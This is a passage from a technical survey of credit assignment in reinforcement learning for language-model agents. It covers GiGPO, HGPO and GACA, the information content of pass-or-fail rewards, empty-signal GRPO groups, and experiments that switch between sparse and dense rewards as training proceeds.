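An agent that attempts the same task several times often returns to the same web page or room. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated states to assign credit to individual steps without additional attempts. The method, GiGPO, groups all the steps taken from the same state and compares the discounted returns that followed.

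Suppose two attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. With a reward of 1 for the purchase and a discount factor of 0.95, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click $0.95^3 = 0.857$ and "next page" zero. Subtracting the average of the three returns gives credits of $+0.35$, $+0.25$ and $-0.60$. These credits rank the actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Without discounting, the wrong click would get as much credit as the right one.

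GiGPO adds this step credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |

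Removing either kind of credit made the results much worse. Finding the groups and calculating the step credit took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

On ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of states occurred more than once. Early in training, over a fifth of the groups contained ten or more steps, partly because the agent kept returning to the same states. Later, most groups had six to eight steps, about one from each of the eight attempts. If no states repeat, GiGPO adds no step credit and becomes GRPO. This is a problem when a tool returns free text, which is rarely identical twice, so *STAPO* (2026) groups such observations by similarity instead. Guo and colleagues create shared states on purpose by growing a tree of answers.

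Grouping by the current observation can also introduce bias. Two agents may both have reached the fridge when only one has already searched the cupboard. That agent is closer to success whatever it does next, so its next action gets credit for the earlier search. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that this bias was substantial, though smaller than the bias from giving every step the credit of the whole attempt. Comparing only steps with identical histories would remove the bias from grouping by observation, but such steps are rare, so the groups are small and the credit is noisy.

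HGPO uses nested groups. The largest contains all steps with the same current state, the next only those that also share the previous state, and so on. HGPO calculates a credit in each group, then averages the credits, giving more weight to groups with longer shared histories. If it looks back two states, the weights can be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging probably removes less noise than the formula in the proof implies, because the proof treats the groups' errors as uncorrelated even though the larger groups contain the smaller ones.

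When the agent could see its last four steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with HGPO succeeded on 94.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 78.1 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 93.3 and 73.2 per cent with GiGPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 0.3 percentage points on ALFWorld and 1.5 on WebShop.

### A different mixture for every step

GiGPO adds whole-attempt and step credit in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, instead chooses the proportions for each step. The method, GACA, keeps GiGPO's groups and gives step $t$ the credit

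$$(1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{attempt}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t.$$

The best weight again depends on the mean squared errors of the two estimates. If their errors are uncorrelated, the weight on step credit should equal the coarse estimate's mean squared error divided by the sum of both. For example, if the coarse estimate has three times the mean squared error of the fine one, the weight on step credit should be 0.75.

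A learner can't measure these errors during training, so GACA uses the model's surprise as a guide. Let $c_t$ be the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the response at step $t$, divided by the average for the attempt. The weight is then

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1).$$

An averagely surprising response gets 0.75, and one that is at least twice as surprising gets 1.

The reasoning behind this has two parts. When responses are less predictable, the agent is more likely to be choosing between different actions. If those actions also differ in value, whole-attempt credit misses more and step credit becomes more useful. The table shows how the 1.5-billion-parameter model did on ALFWorld with fixed, adaptive and shuffled weights:

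| Weight on step credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole attempt only) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step only) | 84.60% |
| Adaptive, average about 0.75 | 96.88% |
| Adaptive, weights shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

The evidence for adapting the mixture is weaker than the evidence for mixing at all. The adaptive mixture beat the best fixed one by only 3.8 points, with one training run per model and the checkpoint chosen by its validation success. GiGPO's results for the same model and task had standard deviations of 1.7 and 4.7 points between training runs, depending on the version, so the 3.8-point difference could be due to chance.

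Longer training also accounts for some of GACA's lead over other methods. When both agents could see two earlier steps, GACA reached 92.2 per cent after 150 updates, about the same as HGPO's 92.8 per cent after 160 iterations. GACA then reached 96.9 per cent after 275 updates and ended at 96.1 per cent after 300.

A separate test supports only the first part of the reasoning. It compared more and less surprising steps from the same attempts by sampling new responses at each. The chance that two responses led to different actions was 18 per cent at the more surprising steps and 10 per cent at the others. But the value of the actions didn't clearly vary more at the more surprising steps. The estimated variation was lower there, with a wide margin of error. The test used the final policy, which already succeeded in almost every attempt, so it is weak evidence about earlier training.

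### Why equal segments are best in theory

The success of adaptive boundaries is compatible with the finding that equal segments give the lowest regret bound, because boundaries do different things in the two settings. Du and colleagues had left open how best to divide an episode into unequal segments, and Liu and colleagues found no benefit from doing so. In their setting, a boundary determines which steps a yes-or-no verdict covers, and a long segment hurts learning because its verdict saturates. In Segment Policy Optimization, a boundary determines only where the learner estimates the value. With nine completions, the variance of that estimate is at most $0.25/9$, however long the segment is.

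The task that Liu and colleagues simulated also had no natural places to put boundaries. The same two actions were best in every state, and the next state was random regardless of the action, so stretches of an episode with the same length were equally informative. In a language model's answer, by contrast, a few uncertain tokens may decide the result, while hundreds of others barely matter.

The two approaches share a mathematical argument. Guo and colleagues treat uncertain tokens as cut points and choose boundaries that minimise the sum of the squared numbers of cut points in the segments. This sum is lowest when every segment has the same number of cut points. For the same reason, the bound of Liu and colleagues is lowest when every segment has the same number of steps.

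The best cut in the theoretical setting also moves if some steps are known not to matter. If only the first ten of 20 steps can earn any reward, with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the cost of a segment depends on the largest reward it can contain, not on its length. Two ten-step segments then have a combined cost of 154, while cutting after the fifth step reduces it to 29. When all 20 steps could earn rewards, cutting after the fifth step had six times the cost of cutting after the tenth. The worst-case bound of Liu and colleagues can't reflect this difference.

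## How the success rate changes what a coarse reward can teach

Whether finer credit is worth the extra effort depends partly on how often the policy already succeeds. A policy learns little from a yes-or-no score if it almost always fails or almost always succeeds. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task, the success rate is $P = p^{10}$, so a small change in $p$, the chance of getting each choice right, can change $P$ a lot.

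### One task at three levels of skill

Information theory measures in bits how much an observation can reveal. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a toss with a nearly certain result carries almost none. A yes-or-no score carries at most

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

bits per attempt, with a peak of one bit at a success rate of 50 per cent. Ten separate marks carry at most $10H(p)$ bits.

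| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Bits in the yes-or-no score | 0.011 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Bits in ten separate marks | 10 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| Chance that eight attempts all get the same score | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Wrong choices in an average failed attempt | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

At $p = 0.5$, the marks carry about 900 times as much information as the yes-or-no score. They carry five times as much at 0.9 and less than twice as much at 0.99. By this measure, the benefit of fine feedback falls steadily as the policy improves. Verdicts on long segments saturate for the same reason.

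### Groups in which every answer gets the same score

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. With $G$ answers, the chance of such a group is

$$P^G + (1-P)^G.$$

For groups of eight, this chance is high at both ends of the table, but marking each choice separately would help only at the low end. Eight failed attempts at $p = 0.5$ contain about 40 right choices and 40 wrong ones, and separate marks would distinguish them. Eight perfect attempts at $p = 0.99$ contain 80 right choices, so separate marks would also show no differences. In real problems, however, a right answer can contain faulty steps. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) adds a signal at both ends, and when all the answers are right, it uses a judge's scores for the quality of the reasoning.

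In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to about 216,000 math problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would still leave 17 per cent without a signal, partly because the model had solved some problems every time and others never.

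They also prove that the size of the update from a mixed group is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the group's $G$ answers are right. Four right answers out of eight therefore give an update about 1.5 times as large as one out of eight, if the right and wrong answers differ equally in both cases. In their model of a single prompt, getting 95 per cent of the average update from a very large group takes 11 answers when the success rate is 50 per cent and 69 when it is 5 per cent.

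The average success rate can hide how much of the training data is useless. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, recorded 800 groups of four answers while training a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. In 69 per cent of the groups, all four answers got the same score, mostly because all were wrong, which made those groups useless for training. If every prompt were equally hard, the model's initial success rate of about 25 per cent would make only 32 per cent of groups useless. If instead the model never solved half of the prompts and solved the others half of the time, the average would still be 25 per cent, but 56 per cent of groups would be useless.

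As the policy improves, the problem can shift from prompts with only wrong answers to prompts with only right ones. In a run described in *Composition-RL* (2026), the share of prompts with only right answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent within 50 training steps and then settled at about 75 per cent. About 5 per cent of prompts had only wrong answers. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that only around 20 per cent of its prompts gave useful differences in score.

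### Getting more from a yes-or-no score

Developers can avoid some of this waste without assigning credit more finely. Several methods listed in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) favour prompts with a success rate near 50 per cent, or choose prompts in proportion to $P(1-P)$. In the tool-calling study, training skips prompts that the model has answered perfectly for several passes through the data.

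Larger groups also help. Nie and colleagues' model scored 25.5 per cent before training and 28.4 per cent after 200 steps of GRPO with groups of four. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7 per cent in the same number of steps. When every right answer instead received a credit of $+1$ and every wrong one $-1$, whatever the rest of the group scored, accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent with groups of four and 85.8 per cent with groups of eight.

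The fixed credits amount to REINFORCE with a baseline of one half and twice the learning rate, so they add no bias. When every answer in a group is wrong, the update now pushes the policy away from all of them. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in a new group will be right. With groups of four, however, the seven training runs ended anywhere between 64.6 and 90.1 per cent.

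*Composition-RL* joins easy prompts into harder ones. In the ten-choice task, a policy with $p = 0.99$ would complete seven tasks in a row about 49 per cent of the time, so a single score for all seven would carry almost one bit. Seven separate scores would carry 3.2 bits for the same 70 choices. Joining the tasks makes useless groups rarer but the feedback coarser. Any overall benefit has to come from something else, such as practice at combining steps that the separate prompts don't require.

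A developer can also give partial credit, so that some failures score higher than others. Suppose four failed answers score $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $-0.4$. The average is $-0.85$, so the last answer gets a credit of $+0.45$ although it is wrong. *CoRPO* (2025) warns that this is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. Positive credit for a failure can be justified, as in the ten-choice task when an attempt gets seven choices right and the average is five. But it biases learning when the partial score rewards something that doesn't lead to success, and a policy that rarely succeeds has few successes to correct that bias. For code, where the partial score can be the share of tests passed, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit sped up early learning but didn't raise the final performance ceiling.

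### Right choices in failed attempts

Whole-attempt credit has another problem that grows with skill. A failed attempt contains on average

$$\frac{10(1-p)}{1-P}$$

wrong choices. At $p = 0.5$ this is five, so blaming the whole attempt also punishes five right choices. At $p = 0.99$, a failed attempt usually contains a single mistake, and the blame falls on nine right choices as well.

Counting choices overstates the harm, because a policy gradient hardly changes a choice that the policy already gives a high probability. With the success rate as the baseline, a failure at $p = 0.99$ has a credit of $-0.904$. At the wrong choice, this moves the log-odds towards the right option by $0.904 \times 0.99 = 0.90$. At each of the nine right choices, it moves the log-odds away from the right option by only $0.904 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, so these nine changes add up to less than a tenth of the useful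 correction.

The blame matters more for choices that remain uncertain. Suppose each attempt includes an eleventh choice between two equally good wordings, which the policy makes at random. The true gradient for this choice is zero, but whole-attempt credit pushes it one way or the other with a standard deviation of $\tfrac12\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. The useful gradient for one of the ten real choices is $P(1-p)$. Relative to that gradient, the noise in the wording choice is

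$$\frac{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}{2P(1-p)},$$

which is 32 at $p = 0.5$, 6.8 at $p = 0.9$ and 16 at $p = 0.99$. Credit for each choice would remove this noise entirely. The gain from fine credit therefore need not fall steadily with skill: here it falls at first and then rises again. Language models make many such choices of wording in every answer.

Developers also tend to set harder tasks as a policy improves. A task with 100 choices has the same success rate at $p = 0.9895$ as the ten-choice task at $p = 0.9$. The yes-or-no score still carries 0.93 bits, but the separate marks carry 8.4 bits instead of 4.7. If tasks lengthen just enough to keep the success rate constant as the policy improves, the final score leaves out more and more of the information in the separate marks.

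*TRACE* describes a failed search that shows how much sound work a failure can contain. An agent looking for the name of an activity had the right answer within reach but discarded it. The method gave the agent's six turns credits of $+1.47$, $+0.13$, $+1.49$, 0, $-4.83$ and $-0.78$. This is one of several examples chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

Studies disagree about where reasoning first goes wrong. *InT* (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of the first errors in failed attempts came after the 50th step, so whole-attempt credit would punish many sound steps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures began early and that the model then wrote many plausible steps based on the error. Those later steps depend on the first mistake, unlike the choices in the ten-choice task. Punishing them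 may do little harm if they are useful only after that mistake, but a learner still needs to find where the failure began.

### How much a final score can convey

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it gets a signal at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens for a single yes-or-no score, which then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent on a long task may write a million tokens, which reduces this to less than 0.000001 bits per token.

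A yes-or-no score compares worse with seeing the right answer when the success rate is low. A learner that sees the right answer gets $-\log_2 P$ bits, where $P$ is its chance of finding that answer itself, so it gets more when success is rarer. In the ten-choice task, this is 10 bits if the chance $p$ of getting each choice right is 0.5, 1.5 bits if $p = 0.9$ and 0.14 bits if $p = 0.99$. The yes-or-no score carries more information than the right answer only when the overall success rate $P$ is above 50 per cent. A policy may spend most of its training below that level. If every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of computation, going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten takes four times as much as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

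*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) derives a limit on how much information about the reward a policy gradient method can get from each attempt. The gradient of an attempt's log-probability depends on the policy and the text but not on the unknown reward function, so information about the reward enters the update only through the credit that multiplies this gradient. The information per attempt is therefore at most the entropy of the credit, however large the model is. If the starting policy never earns a reward, the entropy is zero and the policy learns nothing.

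The limit doesn't apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. An agent that also learns to predict what its tools will return could get much more information from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a limit on available information doesn't show how much a model learns, and that some information is more useful. For example, predicting the exact wording of a careless online comment may help little with any task.

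### Few bits that bear on the goal

A common reply is that a final score carries few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, while most of the information in a text concerns details that don't affect the result. Reinforcement learning can therefore quickly improve a strong model that needs only a small change. It is much less suitable for teaching a language from scratch, which takes far more information.

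Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, provide some evidence for this. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, changing only a handful of added parameters. With 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while training on example solutions reached 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and training on example solutions reached 84 per cent.

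Morris and colleagues' explanation is that example solutions don't show which details matter, so the model has to learn useful and incidental details together. In reinforcement learning, useful features of an answer correlate with higher scores and incidental features don't, so the effects of the incidental ones cancel out over many samples. This remains a hypothesis, and they note that the example solutions came from outside the model and that training on its own answers might give different results. The untrained model's starting score was 76 per cent, but it scored 88 per cent in another evaluation in the paper, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format.

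Thinking Machines found that LoRA could match full training in reinforcement learning even at its smallest setting. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits of information, while the smallest LoRA had 3 million parameters. This fits the view that a final score carries little information, but it doesn't show that those few bits are especially useful.

More speculatively, the reply suggests that strong models tolerate variance better than bias. Early in training, almost any signal related to the goal points roughly the right way, so a biased but low-noise signal can be very useful. A strong model is already close to a good solution, so a systematic push in a slightly wrong direction can make it worse.

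More computation can average out noise but not bias, as the comparison of mean squared errors showed. There is weaker evidence that a model's strength itself makes it sensitive to bias. Language model training often becomes unstable when the model that writes the answers differs slightly from the one being updated, while older game-playing agents learned from long records of past play. But those agents also used different algorithms and tasks, so the difference may not be due to the model's strength. Even if strength does make a model sensitive to bias, a strong model can have a success rate near zero on a hard new task, where it has almost no successes to average.

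### Prompts beyond the base model's reach

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove how much a low success rate can hinder learning in a simplified model of language model training. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options. The learner trains only a linear final layer over fixed features. They also assume a margin $\gamma$, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any alternative, as long as the preceding text is correct.

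The learner starts with a *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, and can check whether a complete response is right. Each check is one reward query. Let $Q(\varepsilon)$ be the chance of a right response that the base model exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Up to logarithmic factors and a slight change in $\varepsilon$, the learner can reduce its average error to $\varepsilon$ with

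$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left[\min\!\left(\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\, k^N\right) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

queries. The first term is the cost of finding right responses. When the current policy gets a prompt wrong, the learner samples other responses until one is right or it reaches a limit. If the base model's chance is $\alpha$, this takes about $1/\alpha$ attempts. Half of the samples come from the base model and half are random guesses, so the cost never needs to be much higher than the $k^N$ attempts that guessing alone would take. The margin limits the number of such searches to about $1/\gamma^2$.

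A base model that guesses in the ten-choice task needs about 1,024 attempts to produce a right response. With 100 choices, it needs about $10^{30}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, on the hardest tasks, no learner that gets only outcome rewards can do substantially better. A learned reward model doesn't remove this barrier, because the learner still has to find a response that the reward model scores as right.

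In the worst case, more pretraining doesn't help unless it almost solves the task by itself. If there are too few labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a base model that does better than guessing on the hardest share $\varepsilon$ of prompts, but substantially more examples let pretraining alone reduce the error to about $\varepsilon$.

Process rewards change the search. Suppose the learner can check after every token whether the response is right so far. It can then try options for the next token until one is right, keep it and move on. The bound becomes

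$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left[N\min\!\left(\frac{1}{Q_{\text{token}}(\varepsilon)},\, k\right) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right],$$

where $Q_{\text{token}}$ is defined like $Q$, but for the least likely token in the right response. The base model now needs a reasonable chance at each next token, given a right start, instead of a reasonable chance at the whole response. For random guesses, finding a right response takes about 20 token checks with ten choices and 200 with 100 choices. Even a good base model can benefit. If it gives every right token a probability of 0.9, a right response of 100 tokens takes about 38,000 complete attempts, but only about 111 token checks.

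Their simulation used responses of 128 tokens, each chosen from 32 options. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and after supervised training the chance of a right response was below $10^{-12}$ at the centres of four of them. They trained the model for another 4,000 steps with 1,024 prompts per step. With outcome rewards, the chance at those four centres stayed at zero and the overall error levelled off, while with process rewards the chance rose and the error kept falling. The theory predicts this, because about four million attempts would almost never produce a success when the chance is less than one in a trillion.

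The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Qwen3-8B and its base model each answered 500 math problems 64 times. The trained model had a higher success rate over much of the difficulty range, but both models had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. However, a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent on a problem would get all 64 answers wrong about half the time. The test therefore can't distinguish problems that are out of reach from problems that are only hard.

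The barrier is also a worst-case result. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which raises the chance of finding one. Training also changes the model's internal features, and practice on easier prompts can raise the success rate on harder ones. The theorem also assumes that process rewards are always accurate. If a learned scorer accepted a wrong token, the search could no longer reach a correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate scorer efficiently.

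## Experiments that change granularity as the policy improves

A policy that rarely succeeds may learn little from a yes-or-no score, so a developer could start with more informative feedback and drop it once the policy begins to succeed. Several groups have tried this, and others have tried the reverse. They usually call a reward *sparse* if only success earns it and *dense* if partial progress also earns some. A dense reward can be a separate score for each step or a single score with more than two possible values.

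### Partial credit before pass or fail

The clearest test of a switch comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language, where a program has to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, the model failed every time, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. They tried three rewards:

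| Reward in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Nearly 100% fully correct |

After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs in that time.

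Training on partial credit alone may stall because a program can pass many tests without being close to a solution. Suppose seven of ten tests use robots that the program should reject. A program that rejects every robot earns 0.7, which may be more than a nearly correct program with one bug earns. Counting right choices in the ten-choice task doesn't have this problem, because every right choice is part of a perfect attempt.

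A short warm-up with partial credit also made learning faster and smoother when the model already succeeded occasionally. But on a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. In all these runs, every token in a program shared one score, so the switch changed the information in the score but not the unit of credit.

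### ExpRL

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for mathematics, with problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. In the first stage, a copy of the original model compares each answer with a human-written solution and scores the answer from 1 to 5. The policy does not have access to that solution. After 230 training steps, the reward becomes pass or fail for another 500 steps. One version of the method scores the complete answer, and the other scores the text so far after each step of the answer.

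The table shows accuracy on four sets of competition problems after both stages:

| First-stage reward | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training in either stage | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| Pass or fail | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Partial credit for the answer | **59.1%** | 61.7% | **49.1%** | **37.9%** |
| Partial credit for each step | 58.1% | **63.4%** | 48.1% | 35.7% |

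Starting with partial credit raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points with one score per answer and by 3.1 with step scores. Most of this advantage appeared before the second stage. Xiang and colleagues didn't test partial credit throughout training, so the results show that starting with it helps, but not that the later switch is necessary.

Scoring each step brought no further gain on average, perhaps because of how the method turns scores into credit. If $s_t$ is the score after step $t$ of $T$, each later step gets $s_t - s_{t-1}$, but the first gets $s_1 - s_T$, so the credits in an answer always sum to zero. With scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the credits are $-0.75$, $+0.25$ and $+0.5$, so the first step of a good answer gets strongly negative credit. A one-step answer gets zero credit. After this training, many answers contained one step marker or none, which left few steps to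 credit separately. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their limit on answer length, because a run with a related model and no limit kept a much wider range of step counts.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of subjects, using only the first stage:

| Subject | Before training | Pass or fail | Partial credit for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.4% | 24.9% | **31.0%** |
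| Science | 41.8% | 46.9% | **48.9%** |
| Coding | 36.5% | **55.0%** | 41.9% |

Partial credit had its largest advantage in mathematics, where the initial success rate was lowest. But science and coding started at similar levels and gave opposite results, so the success rate can't be the whole explanation. The judge recognised correct code more reliably than correct mathematics, which suggests its weakness in coding was scoring partial progress. That could be harder in code because incomplete code may not run, and a good program can look very different from the reference.

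### Fading out guidance in robotics

Robotics researchers often remove guidance as training proceeds, much as Cheng and colleagues reduce the influence of their heuristic. *Dex4D* (2026) rewards a simulated robot hand for keeping its palm and fingers close to an object, then drops these rewards for the second half of training. At the same point, the training set expands from bottles to all objects and the robot slows from 30 actions per second to five. Because all three changes happen at once, we can't tell what removing the rewards achieved.

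*DexMachina* (2025) gradually removes physical help instead. At first, virtual controllers move the object along the intended path, so the robot earns a high task reward while it learns the right motions and contacts. The controllers weaken as learning becomes stable, and the robot takes over moving the object.

Another method, *LEACL* (2026), uses a sequence of simpler tasks and rewards only their completion. It did much better than a method with dense shaping rewards on four of five manipulation tasks. The paper reports that shaping can speed up early learning, while completion rewards lead to more precise movements. However, the two methods differ in more than their rewards. A human-designed curriculum also beat LEACL on three of the five tasks.

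### Sparse reward first

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, argue for the opposite order, by analogy with toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They trained agents with a reward only for reaching the goal, then added rewards for getting closer to it. They tried three switch times, all in the first 40 per cent of training. The table shows final performance, where higher is better. For each order, it gives the average over the three switch times, with the best in brackets:

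| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 123.7 (168.9) | 137.9 (142.4) |
| Pole on a cart | 0.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 (14.6) | 1.0 (1.6) |
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 75.1 (94.2) | 0 (0) |
| Cross maze, second goal | 57.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 (77.2) | 55.0 (57.3) |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 (25.8) | 17.0 (17.6) |

In every task, starting with sparse reward gave the best result when the switch came at the best time. The comparison favours this approach because it was tried with several switch times, while dense reward throughout had only one setting. For the robot arm, the two earlier switches gave about the same result as dense reward throughout, and only the latest switch gave 94.2.

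Park and colleagues attribute the gains to early exploration. In the playroom maze, agents that started with sparse reward took more varied paths, while those with dense reward headed more directly for the goal. The varied experience may give the network a better starting point for later learning. The robot arm never learned the task from sparse reward alone, so its early phase probably helped by providing varied experience rather than successes. Sparse reward can also reduce exploration. In a strategy game, *Action Guidance* (2020) found that agents sometimes failed to learn useful policies, and suggested that too many updates from unrewarded attempts had made them settle on a narrow range of actions.

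The poor results from starting with dense reward don't rule out schedules like ExpRL's. The robot arm lost its dense reward after at most 12 per cent of training. If it rarely reached the goal by then, the sparse reward had little to reinforce. Sun and colleagues' model could have had the same problem, but it produced enough correct programs after the switch to keep learning.

The dense rewards may not preserve the best policy, despite Park and colleagues' suggestion that they do. They use a potential that rises as the agent approaches the goal, but their proof leaves out the potential of the final state. This is valid if attempts never end, but theirs do, so an agent that stops just short of the goal can keep most of the bonus for approaching it. Some tasks also use fixed bonuses, which the proof doesn't cover. In one navigation task, coming near the right object earns 5 points and reaching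 it earns 10. If the agent can collect the first bonus repeatedly, staying nearby earns more than finishing.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu et al., 2025) also adds finer rewards as the policy improves, but separately for each math problem. In a correct answer, each sound passage of reasoning gets a bonus of $\alpha P$ and each faulty one gets $-\alpha P$, where $P$ is the share of correct answers in the group sampled for that problem and $\alpha$ is a constant. The model is therefore free to explore on hard problems and learns to avoid faulty reasoning on problems it usually solves. In a wrong answer, the method penalises only the passages that the final answer relies on. If every answer in the group is wrong, the method, like GRPO, gives no signal.

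A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,800 problems improved by 6.0 percentage points on AIME 2024. That result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the changing bonus contributed.

### When a curriculum helps

A *curriculum* is a planned change in training, usually from easier to harder tasks. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a curriculum is useful. In its model, a learner picks a single number, such as the force of a throw, to try to match a target. The dense reward falls steadily with the squared distance from the target. The sparse reward is a narrow bell curve, so it is almost zero unless the number is close to the target.

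Let $D$ be the starting distance, measured in widths of the target, and $\varepsilon$ the required precision. In the simplest version, the average learning time grows in proportion to

$$\log\frac{D}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ with dense reward,} \qquad \frac{e^{D^2/2}}{D^2} \ \text{ with sparse reward and large } D.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, doubling the distance from 4 to 8 raises the learning time by 19 per cent with dense reward and multiplies it by several billion with sparse reward. A curriculum therefore makes little difference with dense reward, but with sparse reward the learner may need one to learn at all. A good curriculum starts with a wide target and narrows it as the learner gets closer. More random exploration has the same effect as a wider target.

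Sparse reward causes a second problem if actions also take effort. The learner may settle on doing nothing, because small changes take effort without earning any reward. A wide target leads it away from inaction, and the target should narrow only once the learner is close enough not to return to doing nothing. Dense reward avoids this problem but favors giving up some accuracy to save effort. If effort and accuracy have equal weight, the best action is halfway to the target.

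This analysis supports starting with dense reward and ending with sparse reward. It can't reproduce the benefit that Park and colleagues found from exploring first, because its dense reward always points the right way. In a maze, a reward for moving closer to the goal can lead the learner into a dead end. The learner in this analysis also takes only one action per attempt, so there is no credit to divide among steps. The formulas also ignore the noise of individual updates.

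### The same methods at different success rates

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested step-level credit on an easy and a hard version of one task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given end point. The model initially succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on networks with three paths of three points each, and never on networks with ten paths of ten points each.

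On the easy version, whole-answer credit and VinePPO's step credit both solved the task. VinePPO needed fewer training steps, although each took about five times as long. On the hard version, both stayed at zero. All of VinePPO's fresh completions failed, so every step in an answer got zero credit.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried rewarding progress as measured by each of two other models, which already solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard problems. More than half of the steps then got some credit, but the policy still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the policy for their estimates to be useful.

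Dividing credit more finely can't make up for missing information about success. ExpRL's judge gets this information from the reference solution, while VinePPO has only the outcomes of the policy's own attempts.

Other comparisons cover only one starting level each:

- *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a gap of about 10 percentage points in favour of process rewards with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The test had 45 problems, so this is a difference of four or five answers, from single training runs.
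- In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to put parts of a document in order. Partial credit and credit only for a perfect order gave similar results.
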